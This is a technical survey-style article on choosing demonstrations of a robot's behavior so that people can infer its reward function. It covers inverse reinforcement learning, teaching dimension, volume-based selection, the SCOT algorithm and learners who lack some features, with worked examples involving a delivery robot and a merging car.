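# Choosing examples of a robot's behavior that let people infer its objective

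## Why a robot's behavior only partly reveals its objective

Many robots choose their actions by maximizing a reward function (also called an objective), a rule that scores what the robot does. An engineer may write this rule by hand, or the robot may learn it from people. Either way, the people who own the robot or work beside it see its behavior but rarely the rule itself. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore asked which few examples of its behavior a robot should show people so that they can infer its objective and predict what it will do next.

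Some robots have no objective to infer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes finite state machines, controllers in which a designer lists the possible situations and specifies a response to each. For example, a parking gate's controller raises the gate when a car arrives and lowers it once the car has passed. Such a controller doesn't rank actions, and conveying an objective by example makes sense only for robots that rank their actions by reward.

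### States, actions and rewards

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to distinguish a policy from a reward function. The vacuum's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as backing away from stairs. The underlying reward function might give a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling downstairs. The balance between them may produce a cautious route whenever dirt lies near the stairs. An owner can see this route but has to infer how the reward and penalty are balanced.

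The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, as defined in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A state *s* is the situation at one moment (where the vacuum and the dirt are), and an action *a* is something the robot can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and a robot that follows it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a stretch of this behavior that a person sees.

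Most of this literature assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of what the robot is doing:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … = w · φ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, and each reward weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. For the vacuum, the features might be dirt collected, falls and moves made, with weights of 5, −100 and −1. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a feature can be as complicated as one likes, so the weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks.

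Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 5 that lies three steps ahead counts for 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6. Adding up the discounted features along a trajectory gives its feature counts, and weighting those gives its total reward. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

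Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a)

where μ(s, a) stands for the expected feature counts. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q-value.

### What an observer can and cannot infer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first formal statement. The observer knows the environment, watches the robot act, and assumes that the robot acts optimally. If the robot took action *a* in state *s*, then no other available action *b* can have had a higher Q-value:

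w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each comparison of this kind rules out the weights that would have made *b* the better choice. The difficulty is that a great many weights usually survive all the comparisons, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. (The set of survivors has a name, the behavioral equivalence class, and the theory of minimal teaching sets starts from it.)

Some of this surplus is harmless. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every inequality true, so a vacuum with weights (5, −100, −1) and one with weights (50, −1000, −10) behave identically. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. An observer who gets only the scale wrong will still predict every action correctly. Amin and Singh also prove that, in tasks that never end, adding the same constant to the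 reward of every state doesn't change the robot's behavior. If reaching the goal ends the task, however, a bonus for every step would give the robot a reason to delay.

A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Setting w = 0 turns each inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so no evidence can exclude it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still cites the all-zero reward in explaining why IRL is ill-posed. In practice, an observer rules it out by assuming that the robot is trying to achieve something.

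Two sets of weights can also differ in substance and still fit everything the observer has watched, and this is the case that matters for prediction. Amin and Singh give an example in a grid of squares with walls, where an agent always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may be that only *x* carries a reward, or that square *y* carries a smaller one and the agent passes through *y* whenever some shortest path to *x* allows it. Nothing in that grid can separate the two explanations. If the walls are moved so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*, which shows that *y* carries a reward too.

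Watching a robot for longer in the same place does not settle what its objective is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behavior. This hardly matters for a machine that only has to imitate. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert it copies without recovering the expert's reward function. But a person who has to predict what a robot will do in new surroundings needs to know its objective.

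New environments also resolve the ambiguity. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They also proved that an observer who can freely redesign the environment can determine the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Larian and colleagues proved a related result for weighted features. If the possible trajectories in one environment never differ along some relevant combination of features, even unlimited feedback there cannot rule out some weights that a second environment would. For a teacher, choosing where to show the robot therefore comes before choosing how much to show.

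### The empty road and the merge

Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward trades safety against efficiency. On a highway with no other cars nearby, the car stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or timid. When it has to merge into a lane where another car is driving, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in ahead, while a timid one brakes and merges behind.

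To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the car's reward is −(*c* × closeness + *d* × delay), where *c* and *d* are positive. On the empty road, holding speed adds no closeness or delay, while slowing down adds 2 units of delay. Holding speed therefore earns the higher reward for any positive *c* and *d*, so a passenger learns nothing about their ratio. In the merge, suppose going ahead gives a closeness of 4 and a delay of 1, while going behind gives a closeness of 1 and a delay of 3. Going ahead is better when 4*c* + *d* < *c* + 3*d*, that is, when *d* is more than 1.5 times *c*, so a passenger who sees the car cut in learns a lower bound on *d*/*c*.

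In the next clip, the gap is tighter, so cutting in gives a closeness of 8, and everything else is the same. Cutting in is now the better choice only if *d* is more than 3.5 times *c*. If the car brakes, the passenger knows from two short clips that the ratio of *d* to *c* is between 1.5 and 3.5. After an hour of empty highway, the ratio could still have been anything above zero.

People who watch a robot car in ordinary driving often see it in situations where it doesn't need to interact with other cars. Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 simulated highway scenes, each with one other car, and in most of them the robot car could reach its goal without interacting with that car.

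### The robot as teacher

In most robotics research on IRL, a person acts and the robot infers what the person wants. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so the person infers the robot's objective from its behavior. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, places this within a general account of interaction as a two-player game, in which the person does not know the parameters of the robot's reward function and the robot's actions influence whether the person infers them correctly. The practical proposal is a training phase before people start to use the robot. The robot behaves optimally in every scene it shows, and only the scenes are selected for their teaching value. A qualitative sense of the trade-offs, without a formula, is enough for people to anticipate what the robot will do.

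Having a person infer a robot's reward, instead of the reverse, shifts one difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without removing it. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring reward from behavior requires a model of how the two are related, and that every simple model of this relationship is wrong to some degree for humans. If a robot does maximize its reward, a person who assumes so has the right model of the robot. But the robot then needs a model of how the person reasons, which can also be wrong.

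The person watching a robot may well be the one who taught it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) describes someone who shows a robot arm how to insert one chair leg and expects it to finish the chair. The teacher cannot tell whether the arm has learned to insert legs correctly or will break them, so there is a gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned. Because of this gap, a teacher who corrects the robot may spend effort on things it already does well and miss what it gets wrong.

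*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) describes how people can waste effort by teaching a robot what it has already learned. One family member teaches the robot where the cutlery goes on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first returns and teaches the mug again. Losing track of what the robot knows matters because a well-informed teacher is so efficient. A robot that picks its own questions can at best halve the remaining possibilities, on average, with each answer, while a teacher who knows the target can pick an example that rules out three quarters of them. In simulation, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot's beliefs needed about half as many rounds as the robot did when it chose its own questions.

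They propose that the robot show the teacher an ordered pair of trajectories, one better than the other, to convey what it has already learned. They tested this with 101 people who took turns with a simulated co-teacher. The robot's final estimate of the reward was more accurate when it chose pairs by modeling the teacher's false beliefs about what it had learned than when it showed nothing or summarized its own average belief. Participants' own lessons improved the estimate more when the robot chose pairs this way than when it showed nothing, but not more than when it gave the summary. The evidence therefore seems stronger for showing the teacher what the robot has learned than for modeling the teacher's beliefs to decide what to show.

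### Four choices that every method makes

A small set of states or demonstrations that conveys a whole policy goes by the name of policy summary. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem of choosing one in a single line:

maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*) over sets of examples T, with |T| = k

Here *T* is a set of *k* examples, *M* is the learner model (the teacher's assumption about how the observer turns examples into beliefs), π̂(T, M) is the policy that such an observer would reconstruct, π\* is the robot's true policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The designer of a method must choose the pool of candidate examples, the learner model, the quantity to maximize, and how to test whether real people have understood.

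The candidate examples vary widely in size. Lage and colleagues select pairs of a state and an action. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects short runs of consecutive states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) builds on that method. Huang and colleagues select whole traffic scenes, because once the scene is set, the weights determine what the car does. If the pool of candidates contains only empty roads, no selection rule can find a useful example in it.

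As for the learner model, Huang and colleagues treat the observer as a Bayesian who begins with a prior belief P(w) over the weights and updates it with each demonstration ξ:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

In the simplest version, P(ξ | w) is 1 if the demonstration is optimal for those weights and 0 otherwise, which is the elimination used in the merging example. Other methods have no explicit learner. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, picks critical states, where the choice of action has a big impact on the outcome. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the definition of a critical state varied across eight works.

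A designer might choose examples to maximize the probability the observer assigns to the true weights, as in the driving study, the share of the robot's actions the observer would predict correctly, or the reward the reconstructed policy would earn. Examples that score well on one of these measures can score poorly on another. In a simulated HIV-treatment task, Lage and colleagues found one combination of summary and learner that predicted actions poorly but lost little reward.

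Researchers usually test what people have learned by asking them to predict the robot's behavior in situations they have not seen. Narayan tested participants on robots in unfamiliar grid layouts. Huang and colleagues showed four possible trajectories in a new traffic scene and asked which one best matched the car's driving style. They could hardly have asked people to write down the weights in the car's objective, and asking them to demonstrate the style would have been difficult because people find it hard to drive in any style but their own. Getting only the scale of the weights wrong doesn't change a person's predictions, so a prediction test doesn't penalize this harmless error. But the test scenes need to be chosen as carefully as the teaching scenes. A passenger who had learned nothing would still predict the car's behavior correctly on an empty road, so Huang and colleagues deliberately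 picked test scenes that allowed a wide variety of trajectories.

Much of this work also assumes that the person already knows which features matter and lacks only the weights. Abbeel and Ng assumed known features when the learner was a machine, and Huang and colleagues extend the assumption to people. The passenger in the merging example could infer the ratio of their weights from two clips because the passenger knew that only closeness and delay mattered. A passenger who thought the car was avoiding the right-hand lane would have interpreted the same braking differently. If the weighted sum is general only because features can be arbitrarily complicated, then assuming that people know the features may mean assuming that they know something very complicated. Huang and colleagues left the question of how a robot and a person come to agree on the features to future work.

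## The smallest set of demonstrations that fixes a reward function

Two short clips were enough to bound the ratio of the merging car's weights, because each showed a choice between options of similar value. The teacher's problem is to find the smallest set of such clips that conveys an objective. Computer scientists took up this problem in the early 1990s, about two decades before anyone applied it to robots. They began with classification, where an example is a labeled item rather than a state paired with an action.

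### Teaching dimension

The standard measure comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. A concept is a rule that labels every item positive or negative, and a concept class *C* is the set of rules that the learner will consider. A teaching sequence for a rule *c* is a list of labeled items that fits *c* and no other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such list, for whichever rule in the class needs the longest one:

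TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min |T| over teaching sequences T for c )

The set of examples has to work for any learner that infers a rule consistent with them. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could agree on a code in which the seventh possible example stands for the seventh rule, and a single example would be enough to teach any rule.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a good teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In one example, the learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, with numbers above it labeled positive and numbers below it labeled negative. To locate the cut-off to within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it chooses which numbers to have labeled. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one on each side of it and very close together.

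Goldman and Kearns found the same pattern for boxes. To teach a box in *d* dimensions on a grid, a teacher needs 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners inside the box, and one point just outside each of its 2d faces. Some classes need many more examples. Suppose a class contains a rule that accepts every item and, for each item, a rule that rejects only that item. Teaching the rule that accepts everything then requires showing every item, because each example eliminates only one of the other rules.

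Finding the shortest list of examples is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each possible example corresponds to the set of rival rules it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest sets that together contain every rival. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the minimum. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that optimal teaching is NP-hard even for a class as simple as the intersections of two half-spaces. A fast greedy method repeatedly picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals. Goldman and Kearns cite a proof by Chvátal that the resulting list is longer than the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor.

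### Machine teaching

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined the more general problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. The teacher knows the learning algorithm, and the best examples can depend on it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues describe a learner estimating the slope of a line through the origin. If it uses ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough. If it also shrinks its estimates toward zero, the same point produces too shallow a slope, so the teacher has to place the point above the line.

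A teacher of people therefore needs a model of how people learn, though Zhu thought a "good enough" one would do. In a categorization experiment that Zhu reports, people who trained on an optimized set scored 72.5% on a test, against 69.8% for people who trained on random items. The difference was statistically significant but small. (What happens when the teacher's assumption about the learner is wrong is the subject of a later section.)

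### From labels to actions

When a robot teaches its objective, an example is a state together with the action that the robot takes there, and the usual assumption is that the learner does inverse reinforcement learning. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to teach the exact weights, which behavior can never single out. They ask instead for the smallest set of demonstrations *D* from which a learner would derive a policy nearly as good as the robot's:

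minimize |D| subject to w\* · (μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)) ≤ ε

Here w\* stands for the robot's true weights, π\* for its policy, and π̂ for the optimal policy under the weights the learner infers. The vector μ(π) contains the feature counts that a policy π accumulates. The left side of the inequality, the policy loss, is the reward lost by following π̂ instead of π\*.

Each demonstrated action *a* gives the learner the inequality from the previous section, w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0, for every alternative *b*. The weights that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface through the origin. The weights that remain possible lie in all of these half-spaces. They form a cone with its tip at the origin because the scale of the weights doesn't matter.

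Doing this for every state in the environment gives the behavioral equivalence class of the policy, BEC(π\*), which contains all the weights under which the whole policy is optimal. A set of demonstrations supplies only some of these constraints, so its cone, BEC(D), always contains BEC(π\*) and is usually larger. Once the two cones are the same, further demonstrations in that environment don't rule out any more weights.

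Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, the square next to it is gray, and the rest are white. From the top right corner the robot could reach the goal through the gray square, but it goes around by the bottom row, which takes two more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, and w₀ and w₁ as the weights of white and gray squares, its choice implies

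(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539 w₀ ≥ w₁

Both weights are negative here, so the penalty for a gray square is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. This single demonstration determines the whole equivalence class. Brown and Niekum's demonstration from another starting square is equally optimal, but it shows only that gray is no better than white.

### The delivery robot

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a robot that delivers a package across a grid with patches of mud. Its reward is −3 for entering mud and −1 for each step. The observer doesn't know these penalties, so let *m* be the penalty for entering mud and *s* the penalty for each step.

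On one map, the shortest route takes *n* steps and crosses a mud patch, and a route that avoids the mud takes two steps more. The robot takes the detour, so

(n + 2)s ≤ ns + m, and therefore m ≥ 2s

On another map, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot goes straight through:

ns + m ≤ (n + 4)s, and therefore m ≤ 4s

The observer now knows that the penalty for mud is between two and four steps. The second map in Lee and colleagues' drawing has two mud patches, and the calculation works only if the straight route crosses just one of them. If the route crossed both, its penalty would be 6, compared with 4 for the detour, so this robot would go around.

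Maps where only one patch is in the way cannot narrow the range further, because two routes between the same squares of a grid always differ by an even number of steps, so there is no three-step detour to show. But the observer doesn't need a narrower range to predict routes on such maps. Someone who thinks the penalty for mud is 2.5 steps will predict every route there as well as someone who knows it is 3, because both values are in the same equivalence class.

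Reward functions in the same equivalence class can produce different behavior on a new map. Suppose the straight route crosses three patches of mud and the detour is eight steps longer. If the penalty for each patch equals 2.5 steps, the total penalty for crossing is 7.5 and the robot should go through the mud. If it equals 3 steps, the total is 9 and the robot should go around. An equivalence class therefore holds only for a particular set of environments. A teacher who wants people to predict the robot's behavior in a new building has to include that building's choices when computing the class.

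A demonstration can also bound a weight without showing a choice between routes. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an earlier version of the robot, which earns 26 for delivering the package. If the robot spends ten actions on a delivery, an observer can infer that a delivery is worth at least ten steps, since otherwise the robot would have done better not to deliver.

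The 2022 version adds a third feature, a charging station worth 3.5, and the two mud demonstrations do not determine its weight. To measure the remaining uncertainty, Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which removes the arbitrary scale and rules out the all-zero reward. The remaining candidates form a patch on the surface of a sphere, and a smaller patch means the observer knows more about the reward. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) turns the example into a lesson that introduces one constraint at a time, with the lower bound on the penalty for mud before the upper bound.

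### Choosing demonstrations by volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the earliest algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. It measures the observer's uncertainty as the volume of reward weights that are still possible. To estimate this volume, the algorithm draws random weight vectors from a box and finds the fraction that satisfy every constraint so far. It then tries each possible starting point for the next demonstration, adds the demonstration that shrinks this fraction the most, and repeats.

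For the delivery robot, suppose the weights for mud and steps each lie between −1 and 1. The two-step detour leaves 1/16 of the possible combinations if the observer also infers from the robot's directness that the weight for steps is negative. Adding the demonstration where the robot crosses the mud on the other map reduces this to 1/32.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on four navigation tasks with three features each. In two of the tasks, the robot had to reach a single goal over two kinds of terrain, and one demonstration was enough. The method chose a starting point from which two routes earned almost the same reward. A learner given random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do similarly well on these tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two, which had two goals.

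They also tested whether people choose such demonstrations without help. Eighty people recruited online each taught a simulated robot one of the four tasks, trying to use as few examples as possible. Of the 40 who got no advice, 5 chose an optimal set. The other 40 were told to look for paths whose alternatives were also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. Average uncertainty was lower with advice in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In that task, it was 0.54 without advice and 0.30 with it, compared with 0.0006 for the algorithm. People who know an objective can evidently still choose poor examples of it, which is a good reason to have an algorithm choose them.

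### Why ties break the volume method

Brown and Niekum found a serious flaw in this method. Suppose that the delivery robot's straight route crosses two patches of mud and the detour is six steps longer. Both routes cost an extra 6, so both are optimal. If the robot demonstrates each of them once, the observer gets two constraints:

2m ≤ 6s and 6s ≤ 2m, and therefore m = 3s

This is correct and very informative. But the weights that satisfy an equation form a flat sheet, and a flat sheet has zero volume. Random sampling will almost never hit it, so the program registers zero uncertainty and stops, even if no demonstration has involved the charging station. With *k* features, up to *k* − 1 dimensions of uncertainty can remain. The greedy rule even favors these pairs of demonstrations, because nothing else removes as much volume. (A tie between two routes with identical feature counts is harmless,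 since it yields only 0 ≥ 0.)

The method has other problems even without ties. Computing a volume exactly is intractable in general, and estimates from random samples become unreliable as the number of features grows. The method also stops when the remaining volume falls below a threshold, but a small volume may still include weights that lead to bad predictions.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

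Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't measure volume. It lists the constraints that define the equivalence class and looks for a few demonstrations that supply all of them. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the robot's optimal policy and the expected feature counts for every state and action. The counts follow the recursion μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)], where s′ is the next state and the robot follows its policy from there.
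2. Write down the half-space for every state, optimal action and alternative. Together these define BEC(π\*).
3. Delete the redundant constraints. For each constraint, a linear program checks whether the others already imply it.
4. Run the policy from every possible starting state to produce candidate demonstrations, and record which of the remaining constraints each one supplies.
5. Pick the candidate that supplies the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until every constraint is covered.

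For the delivery robot, the list in step 2 might contain m ≥ 2s, m ≤ 4s, m ≤ 6s and s ≥ 0. Step 3 deletes m ≤ 6s, which follows from m ≤ 4s. It also deletes s ≥ 0, because m ≥ 2s and m ≤ 4s together require 2s ≤ 4s, which is false for any negative s. Two short demonstrations, or one longer trip on which the robot faces both choices, can cover the two remaining constraints.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A simulated learner inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, and the researchers counted the states in which the learner's policy then chose a wrong action.

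| Method | State-action pairs | Wrong actions | Time to select (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 |

The volume method took almost three hours with 10 million samples and still got nearly a fifth of the actions wrong. But it stopped after half as many examples as SCOT, so its error rate mostly reflects stopping too early and is weak evidence that its individual choices were worse. The random pairs are a better test of selection because there were about as many of them as SCOT chose. Random selection got 10.1% of actions wrong, while SCOT got 0.7% wrong. Deleting redundant constraints cut the number of examples by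 almost three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy.

Ties don't fully explain why the volume method chooses too few demonstrations. In another test, on 6-by-6 grids, the robot's policy was deterministic, so it never showed two tied actions in the same state. The method still chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features.

Seventeen examples for 81 squares is a small set for a computer but a lot for a person to study and combine. The learner in this experiment was an algorithm that makes the inferences SCOT assumes, so we can't tell from the 0.7% how well people would do.

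SCOT's sets also give a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, because a teacher who knows the reward function should need fewer examples than a learner who doesn't. Brown and Niekum tested such learners on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. Learners that asked about the state where their current best guess risked the largest loss came close to SCOT. Those that asked about the state where they were most unsure which action to take ended up doing no better than those that asked at random.

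### How close greedy selection comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. This can't be right as written, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, and no method can cover all the constraints with fewer than the minimum number of demonstrations.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues distinguish between finding the smallest set that teaches well enough and finding the set that teaches best on a fixed budget. Greedy selection with a budget of *k* demonstrations covers at least 63% as many constraints as the best possible *k* would. SCOT continues until it has covered every constraint, so Chvátal's logarithmic bound applies instead of the 63% guarantee. If no demonstration supplies more than *n* constraints, greedy selection uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times the minimum number of demonstrations.

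SCOT can use more than 1/0.63, or 1.58, times the minimum number of demonstrations, so a more charitable reading also fails. In one example, 30 constraints are arranged in two rows of 15. One demonstration covers the first row and another covers the second. Four other demonstrations cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints, without overlap and with half of each group in each row. Greedy selection first takes the demonstration that covers 16. This leaves 7 uncovered constraints in each row, so it next takes the one that covers 8, and it ends up using all four when two would have been enough. With 62 constraints in the same pattern, it uses five instead of two, and the gap keeps growing as the pattern is extended.

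The error can make SCOT's sets longer than necessary, but they still work because the algorithm covers every constraint. The logarithmic bound is fairly tight when demonstrations are short. If the 9-by-9 grids had four actions, like Brown and Niekum's six-square example, each state-action pair supplied at most three constraints. The bound is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8, so covering the same constraints would have taken at least 9 pairs on average, compared with SCOT's 17.

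Cakmak and Lopes work with something like a budget, and their theorem uses the same factor. The theorem holds for the volume that greedy selection removes, but they state it for the negative of the volume that remains, which would imply that greedy selection beats the best possible set. Even the correct version gives a weak guarantee. If the best set of a given size leaves 1% of the volume, the greedy set could leave 37% without violating the theorem.

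### Zero loss and the edge of the equivalence class

SCOT's other guarantee is Brown and Niekum's proposition that any weights in BEC(π\*) give the learner zero policy loss, as long as the resulting reward isn't the same in every state. But the proposition fails on the boundary of BEC(π\*), which is part of the class.

Someone who watches the delivery robot take a two-step detour might conclude that the penalty for mud is exactly two steps. These weights satisfy m ≥ 2s, so they are in the equivalence class, but they give the detour and the mud the same penalty, so the person can't tell which one the robot will choose. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy gives tied actions equal probability. A policy based on these weights would therefore go through the mud half the time, with a true penalty of 3 instead of 2. The average loss is half a step each time this choice comes up.

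*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) contains an example that shows the same thing, although it was built for another purpose. From its starting state, an agent can go to a place that gives a reward of 1 forever or, through a second choice, to one that gives a reward of 2 forever. If the teacher demonstrates only the second choice, the learner can infer a reward function that gives both places the same reward. The agent's actual policy is optimal under that function, so the function belongs to the equivalence class, but going to the place with a true reward of 1 is also optimal under it.

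The proposition becomes true if the inferred weights make the robot's actions strictly better than every action that is worse under the true reward. Lopes and Melo get a similar effect by assuming that the learner takes each demonstrated action to be better than its alternatives by at least a fixed margin. That learner can't handle ties, because if the robot demonstrated two equally good actions, the learner would conclude that each is better than the other.

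The flaw probably matters little for a learner that picks weights at random from the cone, since it will almost never pick a point on the boundary. It matters more for learners that solve linear programs, whose solutions usually lie at corners. It could also matter for people, if they treat a bound as an estimate and take a two-step detour to mean that mud is exactly as bad as two extra steps. Covering every constraint in BEC(π\*) doesn't prevent this mistake.

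### Teaching with rewards instead of demonstrations

Other researchers have worked out teaching dimensions for reinforcement learning more generally. In *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012), Walsh and Goschin adapt the idea to noisy data and to teachers who can only show what is reachable from their current state. They describe optimal teaching as a decision problem that is often too hard to solve exactly, so they use approximations.

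Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, studied a teacher who gives rewards and punishments, like a dog trainer with treats. The student is a Q-learner, which keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action and updates one entry after each experience. Their teaching dimension is the expected number of steps needed in the worst case, and it depends heavily on how much the teacher controls. With *S* states and *A* actions:

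- A teacher who controls everything, including the student's actions, needs *S* steps, one for each state.
- If the student chooses its own actions, the teacher needs S(A − 1) steps, because it may have to punish every wrong action before the student tries the right one.
- If the teacher must also respect which moves are possible in the environment, the number grows in proportion to (1/(1 − ε))ᴰ, where ε is the probability that the student tries something other than its current favorite action and *D* is the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach.
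- If chance decides where each move leads, the bound grows by a further factor of 1/p for each of those *D* steps, where *p* is the smallest nonzero transition probability.

On a 9-by-9 grid with four actions, the first two formulas give 81 and 243 steps. In the third case, if the student explores 10% of the time, the exponential factor is about 8 when the hardest state is 20 steps away and about 190 when it is 50 steps away. The factor grows with distance because the teacher must lead the student to a state before teaching anything there, and any stray move on the way can make the attempt fail. The results hold for a whole family of Q-learning algorithms, and *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) likewise reports that every learner in the family it studies has the same teaching dimension.

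Demonstrations mostly avoid the difficulty of getting a robot to the important states because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a robot that follows its optimal policy visits them anyway. Weighted features also help, because a choice in one square can reveal the value of every square with the same features. SCOT needed about 17 examples on average for 81 squares, whereas a Q-learner that treats every square separately can need 81, even when the teacher has complete control.

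## Learners with other features, other abilities or unknown methods

SCOT's sets of demonstrations are small because they are designed for a learner that perceives the same features as the robot, knows what each action does and combines all the constraints correctly. Several researchers have studied what happens when one of these assumptions fails, almost always with simulated learners. In most of this work the learner has to do the task itself, so the researchers measure success by the reward its policy earns, not by how well it predicts the teacher.

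### Features the learner cannot perceive

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that lacks some of the features in the teacher's reward function. The learner perceives only Aφ(s), where φ(s) are the teacher's features and *A* is a matrix that, in the simplest case, keeps some features and drops the others. The learner looks for a policy whose feature counts match the teacher's in the features it perceives.

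Their small example has five squares in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle square. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two squares, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. A policy that does the same at the left-hand end earns −0.75, but it passes through the middle square equally often, averaged over all starting squares. The learner therefore can't tell the two policies apart, however many optimal demonstrations it gets.

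The teacher can limit the learner's possible loss by alternating between the middle square and the one to its right. At worst, the learner then alternates between the middle square and the one to its left, which earns −0.25. If the learner were equally likely to go either way, both lessons would earn zero on average. Alternating doesn't help when people need to predict the robot, because it shows them something the robot doesn't normally do.

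Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\* · v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

where the true weights w\* have length 1. Each *v* is a change in the features that the learner can't perceive, and ρ is the most that such a change can matter to the reward. If the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the length of the part of w\* that belongs to them. The delivery robot's weights were −3 for mud, −1 for a step and 3.5 for the charging station, which gives a vector of length 4.72. Someone who doesn't know about mud has a teaching risk of 3/4.72, or 0.64. For someone who knows only about steps, it is 0.98.

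The risk appears in a bound on the difference in true reward between the teacher's policy and the learner's:

difference < ε/σ + ρ × D

Here ε bounds the distance between the learner's and the teacher's feature counts, measured in the features the learner perceives, and *D* is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The factor σ corrects for any shrinking by *A* and equals 1 if *A* only drops features.

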